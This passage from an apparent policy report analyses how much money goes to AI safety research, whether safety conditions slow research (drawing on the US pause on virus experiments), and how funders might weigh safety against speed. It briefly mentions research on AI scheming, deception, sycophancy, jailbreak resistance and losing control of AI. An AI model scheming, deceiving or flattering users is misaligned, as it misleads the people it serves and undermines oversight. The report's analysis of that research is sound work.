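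These amounts are commitments, and many cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three years. If Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants last two years on average, they will pay for about $500 million of work a year. Some of that work is not research, since safety funders also pay for training courses, events and policy work.

Coefficient Giving's public grant database listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million from its main AI fund for 2025. By the autumn of 2026, it listed only 75 grants worth $240.6 million for 2026. The 2026 figures are incomplete, because the database left out several of the year's largest grants, including the one to Resolution, so they don't show that funding fell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose lists seem more complete, recommended 88 grants worth $34.3 million in 2025 and 115 worth $63.1 million in its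 main round of 2026.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets and tries to work out how much could reach AI safety in the future. The $370 billion is wealth that people might give away over many years, to any cause, so it is not comparable to a yearly budget.

### Government budgets

Britain allows the fairest comparison of public spending on AI safety and AI research, because both budgets cover the same four years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is an average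 of £400 million a year, so the institute would get £15 for every £100 UKRI commits to AI.

This ratio is high, but it does not measure safety's share of British AI research. The institute spends part of its budget on testing companies' models, and UKRI funds some work that a wide definition of safety would include, such as explainable AI. The trend is less favourable to safety, since the institute's budget falls by 9% before inflation while the government describes UKRI's commitment to AI as a record.

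Britain's other figures are harder to use. The AI Security Institute reports that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but these are national facilities, so the sum is not part of its budget. DSIT has backed a Sovereign AI Unit with "up to £500 million", which is a maximum rather than a yearly budget. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing time for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which it values at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year.

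In the United States, NSF planned to spend $635.7 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year and requested $655.2 million for 2026, an increase of 3%. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request, has no separate line for safety. It lists robustness and explainability among many subjects, including robotics and faster hardware. The request would cut AI funding by 17% in the computing directorate, the most natural funder of technical safety research, and more than double it in biology.

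NSF's first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards totalled $10.9 million, equal to 1.7% of the 2024 budget. This percentage is not a reliable measure of safety research's share, because the awards date from 2023, philanthropic money paid for part of the programme, and other NSF programmes may support safety research too.

Comparisons between public and private money often mix periods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. The government total averages $1.7 billion a year, so private investment in 2025 was about 168 times the average yearly public figure, rather than the 14 times that the two totals suggest. This comparison is still rough, because private investment also pays for sales staff and offices.

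### What companies spend

Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026. The charities' $1.85 billion is roughly 0.2% of this, but the comparison is misleading because the $1 trillion includes data centres that serve paying customers, and the companies' own safety teams use some of the same computers.

A fair comparison would compare a company's spending on safety research with its total research spending, including staff and computing time, but no leading company appears to publish both figures. A survey in Stanford HAI's index found that 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. However, this spending includes things like specialist staff, software and legal services, and the survey covers businesses in general rather than AI laboratories.

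Some people count publications as a substitute for spending figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis, used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall may only mean that Anthropic was writing more about its products. The method also gives a short post the same weight as a project that took a year and millions of dollars of computing.

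### Safety's share of research papers

Conference papers are easier to count than research funding. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Silva defines safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A separate ethics category covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Neither category includes work on making ordinary AI systems reliable.

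*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* applies a similar method to three of the largest conferences and includes part of 2026. Two other counts use keyword searches and define the subject more broadly. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) includes factual errors, hate speech and fairness, and Stanford HAI counts "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety.

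| Count | Definition | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva, safety | Narrow | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Narrow | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, without NeurIPS) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Wide | 9% (2022) | 12% (2025) |
| Stanford HAI, general conferences | Wide | About 8% (2019) | About 8% (2025) |
| Silva, ethics | Harms to people and groups | 5% (2020) | 6% (2025) |

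An older figure of 2% still circulates. It comes from a Georgetown University study of papers from 2017 to 2022, which DailyAI reported in *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). That study covered AI research in general, while the later figures cover only a few leading conferences, so comparing them doesn't show that safety's share has tripled or quadrupled since.

Both narrow counts show a steep rise, most of it since 2023. Stanford HAI's count is flat, but its keywords may miss many papers. It found 641 papers on security and safety in 2025, whereas Silva found 1,282 that year under a narrower definition. Silva covered more conferences, but *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 999 at two conferences in 2026. A language model can identify a safety paper that uses none of the expected words. It also makes mistakes, though a second model's output matched that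 of Silva's model for 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep.

The number of safety papers is an imperfect measure of funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces 18 research directions since 2005, finds that funding and research attention rarely move together and that one tends to follow the other by years. Much safety research also happens without money labelled as safety funding. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three large conferences had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the analysts tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did (16%). The analysts probably missed some links, but most of the growth came from other sources, presumably universities, companies and general research grants. The charities' total therefore leaves out a large and growing part of global spending on safety research.

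### How the definition changes the answer

Safety and ethics papers together made up 12.4% of Silva's total in 2025, almost twice the share of safety papers alone. A much stricter definition would count only research directly about catastrophe. Over six years, Silva found 28 papers on controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks, or 1.3% of the safety papers and 0.04% of all papers. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers dealt with interpretability, attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, or alignment training.

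The share of research money that a company reports spending on safety can depend heavily on whether it counts alignment training. This training teaches a model to follow instructions, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research, including $10 million on interpretability and $90 million on alignment training. It could accurately report a safety share of 1% if it counts only interpretability, or 10% if it counts both.

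People who favour a narrow definition can argue that a wide one includes work companies would do anyway. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that AI companies work on factual errors partly because customers want a product they can trust. But a narrow definition can leave out existing harms. Silva objects that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Even with a wide definition, Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers among 18,000 in 2025 on how AI affects people's thinking and mental health.

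Research on AI safety and research on AI ethics overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,550 papers and found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both fields. They describe the fields as competing for scarce funding and attention, but a grant for research on transparency could count towards either.

### Gains and losses since 2024

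Narrow safety has gained the most. Its share of papers in Silva's count rose from 4.0% in 2024 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics for the first time, and its charitable funding has grown even faster. Within Stanford HAI's wider category, papers on privacy increased by 33% in 2025, security and safety by 23%, transparency by 14%, and fairness by 13%. But Silva's totals show that the conferences grew by nearly 40% from 2024 to 2025, so even privacy's share of papers may have fallen.

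Ethics research has grown in absolute terms, but its share of research at the general machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. There is no comparable figure for funding. In the United States, misinformation research clearly lost funding when NSF cancelled grants in 2025, and the new AI Forge programme funds only technical work.

Figures by country exist only for the wide definition. Stanford HAI counted 788 responsible AI papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024. A year later it counted 394 from the United States and 812 from China. European output fell in both years. It would be surprising if American output had really halved in a year when the worldwide total rose by 19%. China publishes more AI research overall, but a change in how the index assigned papers to countries could explain part of the reversal. The counts also don't show who funded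 the papers, so they can't establish that Chinese funders now spend more on safety than American ones.

### The missing figures

Company spending is the largest gap in the data. If the leading AI companies reported their research staff and computing time by project, outsiders could calculate safety's share under both a narrow and a wide definition of safety research. They could also see whether that share had grown since 2024 or whether the companies had only published more about safety. Governments could help by marking safety projects in their grant databases.

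The scores of rejected proposals would help show whether funders have come to value safety more, which is separate from how much they spend on it. Suppose an agency funded 10 of 50 safety proposals in 2024 and 20 of 200 in 2026. Its safety awards would have doubled while its acceptance rate for safety proposals halved. If the rejected safety proposals had scored higher than the capabilities proposals it funded, safety would be at a disadvantage, but if they had scored lower, the agency may just have received more weak safety proposals. The agency has these scores, but outsiders usually see only the funded projects.

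## Whether safety conditions slow or exclude research projects

Safety conditions could hold back good research by delaying projects, adding paperwork, causing proposals to be refused, or diverting money to other subjects. Little is known about rejected proposals, so anyone looking for these effects has to piece the evidence together.

To measure delay, a funder would record the time between choosing a project and first paying it, and compare projects that had a safety review with similar ones that did not. The comparison is needed because a review that runs while the grants office is still drafting the contract may add no delay. Paperwork can be measured in the hours that applicants and reviewers spend on it. Exclusions are hard to count because a full count would include not only refusals but also people who withdrew, or who never applied because they expected trouble. A shift of money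 from one subject to another is the hardest effect to show, since it depends on what the funder would otherwise have paid for.

The same delay also hurts short projects more than long ones. A two-week review takes up about 1% of a three-year grant but 5% of a nine-month Genesis project.

### The pause on virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

The clearest case of a funder stopping research for safety comes from virology. By late 2011, scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that a group of researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but kept their moratorium in place for a year.

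Scientists call these experiments gain-of-function research, because the virus gains a new ability. Supporters hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

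The U.S. pause in funding for high-risk virus research halted 21 projects, 10 of which later received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government had expected to need about a year to write a new policy, but it kept the pause in place for 38 months. Its biosecurity advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, about halfway through the pause.

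At first the pause also stopped work that officials had not meant to stop. KCUR (2014) reported that a flu researcher's stop order covered surveillance of circulating viruses, and that other researchers feared for their work on animal models of MERS during an outbreak of the disease. By late November, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had written to the researchers that it did not intend to stop surveillance. It was also considering exceptions for the animal studies, according to the advisory board's minutes (NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014)). At the same meeting, the coronavirus researcher Mark Denison said that the pause affected only a few laboratories, but severely.

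People still disagree about how much harm the delay did. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who already had government approval for further H5N1 studies, told NPR (2014) that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said in 2017 that such experiments had "done almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic. If Lipsitch is right, the delay did society little harm, although the researchers still lost three years.

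### Four reviews in seven years

When the pause ended in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services began to review proposals for experiments likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Officials above NIH considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. Epstein reports that they reviewed only four projects in seven years.

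| Submitted | Result |
|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Approved, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits |
| 2019 | Funded without the part that would enhance a pathogen |
| 2024 | Not approved |

Both projects from 2018 had been waiting since the pause. Together with the 10 exempted projects, they account for 12 of the 21 halted projects. Researchers may have redesigned the other nine, found other funding for them or abandoned them.

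Four reviews, one of which ended in refusal, are too few to judge how strict the process was, and the process may have missed most of the relevant research. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may work at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If neither explains the high count, most of this research was escaping review. A review requirement can appear to do little harm to science because it is applied to few projects.

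### What changed in May 2025

The government's broader rules, written in 2024, were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials, by executive order, to replace the rules and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". Universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials had 120 days to write the replacement but took 441 days.

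In the meantime, agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics thought the order was blocking research that was not especially dangerous.

The new policy, approved in July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment that officials could previously approve after review. It seems to cover every pathogen, and a government board, rather than the agency that wants to fund the work, will examine doubtful cases. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 40 projects remain suspended. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials interpret it.

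CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Biologists who use AI face no such ban, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will only monitor developments in that area.

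Even in 2025, pathogen safety was a minor reason for losing a grant. The Becker's Hospital Review article *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* notes that NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants between March and June of that year, although judges have ordered the government to reverse some of those cuts.

### Why a pause would work differently in AI

NIH's first stop orders went to only 14 institutions, and officials knew of no other federally funded projects that the pause might cover. AI research is spread much more widely. A single Genesis call drew about 5,000 applications, and almost any of those teams might develop a method that others could use in a dangerous system.

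Dangerous virus experiments are also easier to define, though still not easy. Epstein describes an NIH grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, which researchers could check in a laboratory, they had to stop and report it. An equally simple limit is hard to write for an AI model, because the harm depends on who uses the model and what they connect it to.

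Virologists depend heavily on public money. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, had approval for bird flu studies before the pause and still hoped to resubmit them when it ended. AI researchers have more alternatives, since private investment in AI is many times larger than public funding. The pause and the rules that followed it applied only to federal money, and the 2026 policy contains only a promise to explore controls on private research. A similar pause on public AI grants would not stop most AI research, including work at the companies that build the most powerful models.

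AI also moves faster. A pause of 38 months would outlast three AI Forge projects carried out one after another.

### The cost of ethics review

Most AI ethics reviews aim to change projects rather than stop them, and they seem to delay research far less than a pause would. But the best-known figures for how long reviews take, one to two weeks at Stanford and 30 days in China, are not measurements, and nobody appears to have published how long AI projects actually waited.

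Both the wait and the result can also depend on who does the reviewing. Institutional review boards, for example, reach varying verdicts. During the virus pause, NIH-funded researchers had about 90 days to submit material so that officials could judge their work case by case, while a board inside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided that the agency's own projects were unaffected. Such differences can harm a speed-focused project more than a slow but predictable committee, because a team can plan around a known wait.

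Ethics paperwork looks modest compared with the other demands of a grant. A Horizon Europe ethics self-assessment runs to about four pages plus any annex. It should take far less time than lump-sum grants save on financial reporting, although a project that needs a full ethics assessment will have more to write.

Safety conditions probably burden small institutions more, because much of the cost of meeting them is fixed. Suppose a university employs an ethics officer for $120,000 a year. If it has 400 AI projects, the officer costs $300 per project, but a college with four projects would pay $30,000 for each. The college could share an officer with its neighbours, much as a Chinese institution can hire a service centre instead of setting up its own committee. The programmes do not seem to publish costs by size of institution, so it is unclear how large the difference is in practice.

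There is even less evidence about whether review prevents harm. In the virus programme, officials required safer designs for two projects, and in Stanford's interviews four of 16 grantees named a concrete change. Safer plans are encouraging, but they do not show that an accident would otherwise have happened.

Serious accidents are rare, so a funder would need a very large sample to detect whether review prevents them. Suppose review cut the risk from two accidents per thousand projects to one. A programme with 41 projects would probably have no accidents either way. The roughly 15,000 projects that have been through Horizon Europe's review would have about 15 accidents instead of 30. That difference would be detectable, but only with systematic records of accidents and a comparison group of similar projects that had no review. The Commission does not keep such records.

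### Safety scores that measure capability

Funding safety research can also leave less money for other subjects. The AI Security Institute's planned budget would noticeably increase Britain's public spending on general AI research, but NSF's first awards for safe learning systems were too small to affect other fields much. Much of the charitable money for safety comes from donors who would probably not have spent it on making AI more capable.

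Funders can also pay for capabilities research labelled as safety research. Applicants may mislabel their work on purpose, but they can also do so in good faith, because some standard safety tests mostly measure capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated this with 26 chat models. They took each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. Then they used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the set of weights, one per test, that best separated the models. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results:

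capability score = w₁ × result₁ + w₂ × result₂ + … + w₁₂ × result₁₂

This one number captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
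|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used to study how people could supervise AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
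| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA resemble capability tests, and a developer could raise both scores by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found strong correlations with capability for about half of the safety tests. The results for sycophancy and weapons knowledge are more worrying, because more capable models did worse.

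Their discussion of calibration shows how a measure can mislead. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Suppose one version of the ambulance model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another version always gives 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time. It is less well calibrated but scores better, at 0.10, because it is more accurate. A funder that rewarded low Brier scores would be paying mostly for accuracy.

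A funder could make the same mistake with a whole programme. Suppose it offers $1 million to the team that most improves a model's truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA. One team trains a larger model and gains ten points. A second team keeps the model the same size, trains it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and gains two. The first team wins without misrepresenting its work, and the funder has spent its safety budget on a more capable model.

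Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to present their work as safety research to appeal to grant-makers. But they studied tests, not grant applications, so they show that such relabelling is possible but not how often it happens. To find out, someone would have to remove the labels from a set of funded projects and ask independent experts what each one mainly achieved.

### Replies and later studies

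A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more accurate ambulance model misses fewer cardiac arrests, which makes it safer even though the improvement comes from greater capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, but point out that they can also do more harm when misused. They argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that bigger models will not solve by themselves. A funder following this advice would not pay for improvements that companies will make anyway.

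On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, a reader of the summary *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that researchers also need to know how much a safety score rises as models improve, not just how closely it correlates with capability. If every model scores between 91 and 92 on a safety test, even a perfect correlation hardly matters, because nobody could advertise such a small gain as a breakthrough. The summary warns that correlations can change over time. For example, TruthfulQA scores seemed less closely tied to model size among weaker models.

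The number of models also limits how precise the correlations are. If all 26 took the Discrim-Eval test, the true correlation could plausibly range from about zero to 64%, while the plausible range for ETHICS would stay above 60%. The strong correlations are therefore more trustworthy than the moderate ones.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 newer models. Among their first seven models, those that did better on one safety test tended to do worse on another (a correlation of −0.64), but the pattern disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

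They also showed that the answer can depend on how researchers score a single test. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of an AI agent's actions from unsafe ones. Its main score, which rewards catching unsafe records and avoiding false alarms, correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. The share of safe records that a model correctly recognised correlated with it at only 0.16. A program that called every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

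Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. The safest of the 18 models by this measure, Llama-3.1-8B, scored second-lowest on a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused the harmful tasks or been too weak to finish them, and the AgentHarm score does not distinguish these. A funder that relied on AgentHarm could reward incompetence, the opposite of the mistake Ren and colleagues describe.

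Other recent work suggests that safety funding can still produce improvements that greater capability does not. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general improvements would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several tests in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it calls this evidence preliminary. Funders cannot count on companies to solve such problems just by building more capable models.

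### Who can take the project elsewhere?

There is little sign that safety conditions shut speed-focused AI projects out of funding. Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year. About 17 of every 18 applications to the Genesis call, which has no separate safety criterion, were unsuccessful. A speed-focused team is far more likely to lose to a competing proposal than to be rejected by an ethics reviewer. These figures leave out people who never applied, so safety conditions could still deter some researchers from applying.

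A team that dislikes a public funder's conditions may be able to turn to a company or to investors. If the ambulance model is almost ready to sell, its developers could found a start-up and look for venture capital. That might not save time, since finding investors can easily take longer than a two-week review. Looking for investors would make more sense if the funder had refused the project or set a safety condition that would make the product less profitable.

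Nobody seems to have counted the AI projects that leave public funding because of safety conditions. A funder could ask applicants who withdrew why they did so, and check a year later who was funding the work. If the riskiest teams left, the funder's remaining projects would look safer, but the risky work would continue at a company. China's rules are harder to escape this way because they apply regardless of who funds the research.

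Many academics do not have that choice. A researcher who wants to know whether ambulances reach poor districts more slowly has nothing to sell, and companies that make dispatch software may not welcome the answer. Someone proving theorems about learning algorithms may have no product for years. Company grants can also carry restrictions, such as Thinking Machines Lab's right to approve publications. Safety conditions on public grants may therefore mostly burden academics who have no other source of funding, including many whose research poses little danger, while the speed-focused projects that worry critics most can often find other money.

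## Ways a funder can weigh safety against speed

Nobody has measured well how much safety conditions hinder research or how much harm they prevent, so a funder has to choose its rules partly by reasoning. Simple arithmetic helps, because to do it the funder must state how much harm it would risk for an earlier result. The Pentagon did not state this when it ranked the risks of delay above those of imperfect alignment.

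### A score and a gate applied to the same proposals

Suppose reviewers rate proposals from 0 to 10 for merit and for safety. Proposal A, a fast new method for dispatching ambulances, gets 9 for merit and 3 for safety. Proposal B, a slower method with better safeguards, gets 7 and 8. Under a scored criterion, safety has a weight w between 0 and 1, and merit has the rest:

A's total = 9(1 − w) + 3w = 9 − 6w

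B's total = 7(1 − w) + 8w = 7 + w

Suppose proposal A scores 3 for safety and 9 on the other criteria, while proposal B scores 8 for safety and 7 on the others. If safety counts for 10% of the total, A wins by 8.4 to 7.1. B wins only if safety counts for more than 2/7 of the total, or about 29%. A funder that requires a safety score of at least 4 excludes A at any weight, even if A is the only proposal likely to work.

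A funder can score safety alongside scientific merit when a project's benefits could outweigh its harms, as with a tutoring program that sometimes wastes pupils' time. A pass-fail safety requirement is better for harms that no scientific merit could justify, especially if they would fall on people who gain nothing from the project. For example, a funder should reject a proposal for a system that designs nerve agents, even if the chemistry is excellent.

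However, a small scoring error can decide whether a project passes a gate. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to rate a project correctly, one point too low or one point too high. A third of the projects that deserve a 4 will fail the gate, and a third of those that deserve a 3 will pass. Under a score with a 30% weight for safety, a one-point error changes a project's total by only 0.3 points.

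A gate also gives applicants no reason to do better than the minimum. If A's team raises its safety rating from 3 to 4, A passes the gate and, at a weight of 10%, still beats B. A funder can combine the two rules by setting a low gate that rejects only intolerable projects and scoring the rest. It can also let applicants revise a plan that fails, as Stanford does.

### When a review is worth its delay

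A review prevents some harm but takes time and money. Suppose a project has a probability q of causing serious harm, valued at H, so its expected harm is q·H. A review that reduces that probability by a fraction e prevents harm worth q·e·H on average.

The cost of waiting depends on how quickly the result loses value. Let V be the value of a successful result today, p the chance of success, and r the rate at which the value shrinks each month. After a delay of d months, a fraction exp(−r·d) of the value remains, so the delay costs p·V·(1 − exp(−r·d)) on average. The review itself costs c. It is worth doing when

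q·e·H > p·V·(1 − exp(−r·d)) + c

The ambulance model has a 30% chance of success and would be worth $100 million to the public if it succeeded. That value shrinks by about 4% a month (r = 0.04), perhaps because better models are on the way. The review takes two months, costs $0.2 million, and removes 30% of the chance of a failure that would do $500 million of harm.

The loss from delay is 0.3 × 100 × (1 − exp(−0.08)), or about 2.3, and the review itself brings the total to 2.5. The review prevents harm worth q × 0.3 × 500, or 150q, so it is worthwhile when q is above 2.5/150, or about 1.7%. Different assumptions change this threshold substantially.

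| Change to the example | Review pays when q is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.7% |
| The review takes half a month | 0.5% |
| The review causes no delay, because it runs alongside other work | 0.13% |
| The review removes only 10% of the chance of harm | 5% |
| The harm would be ten times as large | 0.17% |
| In an emergency, the result loses about 39% of its value each month | 13% |

The share of harm that a review removes matters as much as the size of the harm, but funders know very little about that share. If a funder can only place it between 10% and 30%, its threshold could be anywhere from 5% down to 1.7%.

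The formula assumes that the funder counts harm and benefit to everyone in the same units, and that the review makes a project safer without stopping it or changing its chance of success. If the review stopped a good project, the public would lose the whole p·V. The formula also assumes that value declines smoothly, but a tool for monitoring an election is worth almost nothing the day after the vote. Because the formula compares averages, it treats a 1% chance of losing 500 like a certain loss of 5. That is reasonable when a funder has many projects with moderate risks, but not when a project could cause a disaster from which nobody could recover.

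A funder can judge a pause by how long it delays the result, which may be more or less than the length of the pause. Anthropic's six-week training delay, for example, may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Repeated pauses can add up to a longer delay than any one of them. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled a rule that makes companies wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research. In their results, the rule delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The delay was limited because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

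### If a rival would do the work anyway

A safety review can be worthwhile even when another team might do the same work, though funders often hear that caution is pointless in that case. If the ambulance model has a 2% chance of causing the harm, a review prevents harm worth 3.0, while the delay loses benefits worth 2.3 and the fees are 0.2. If there is also a 50% chance that another team would build the same model at the same time, with the same risks, the harm prevented falls to 1.5, because half the time the rival would cause it anyway. The loss from delay also halves, to 1.15, because half the time the public would get the benefit from the rival. The review is still worthwhile, since it prevents harm worth 1.5 and the delay and fees total 1.35.

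The margin is smaller because the cost of the review does not shrink. In this example, the review stops being worth its cost to the funder once the rival's chance of doing the work exceeds about 71%, since it would then rarely change what happens to the public.

This reply fails if the funder wants the benefit for itself. A defence ministry, for example, gains nothing when an enemy builds the same weapon first. For such a funder, the rival halves the harm that the review prevents but doesn't reduce the loss from delay, so the review prevents a harm of 1.5 but causes a loss of 2.5.

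It can also fail if the delay helps a careless rival finish first. Suppose only the first team to finish will sell its model, and the rival's model has a 4% chance of causing the harm. The review would reduce the chance that the funded team's model causes it from 2% to 1.4%. If the two-month delay makes the rival ten percentage points more likely to finish first, it adds expected harm of 0.1 × (4% − 1.4%) × 500, or 1.3, which is more than the 0.5 the review would otherwise have gained. But a review becomes more valuable if the team publishes its safeguards and the rival copies them.

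### What models of an AI race add

Much of the argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, rests on the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this argument but rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt winner and loser alike, so the risk of one doesn't affect either side's decision, but the fear of coming second does.

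In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that rival firms may hold back if the danger is great enough. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome, because the leader would rather pause. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

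Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A funder therefore should not assume that rivals will continue work that everyone knows is very dangerous, but it has more reason to worry about rivals that work in secret.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the winner of a safe race gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that expects W to be small has less reason to risk disaster by racing, because it would still do fairly well in second place.

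A limit on research achieves much more when every company adopts it than when only one does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. When only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only part of the way. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers illustrate how the race works but are not a forecast.

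Gan also considers an accord on superintelligence that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. A funder that adds an audit to its grants may make the work more careful, but the audit is unlikely to remove the incentive to hurry.

Delaying a team may even make it less careful later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players tended to make unsafe choices when they fell behind. That finding came from an exploratory analysis of a short, artificial game in which players risked harm only to themselves. But governments may behave similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear lagging behind a rival might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control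 of AI.

### Differential technological development

A funder can ask which technologies should arrive first instead of how long to delay a project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. A funder that followed it might pay for software that detects intruders before paying for AI agents that break into computers.

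Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) write in *Differential technology development* that the strategy requires the ability to foresee what a technology will do and to change the timing of its arrival. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, and recommend that government and philanthropic funders use the approach as one consideration among several.

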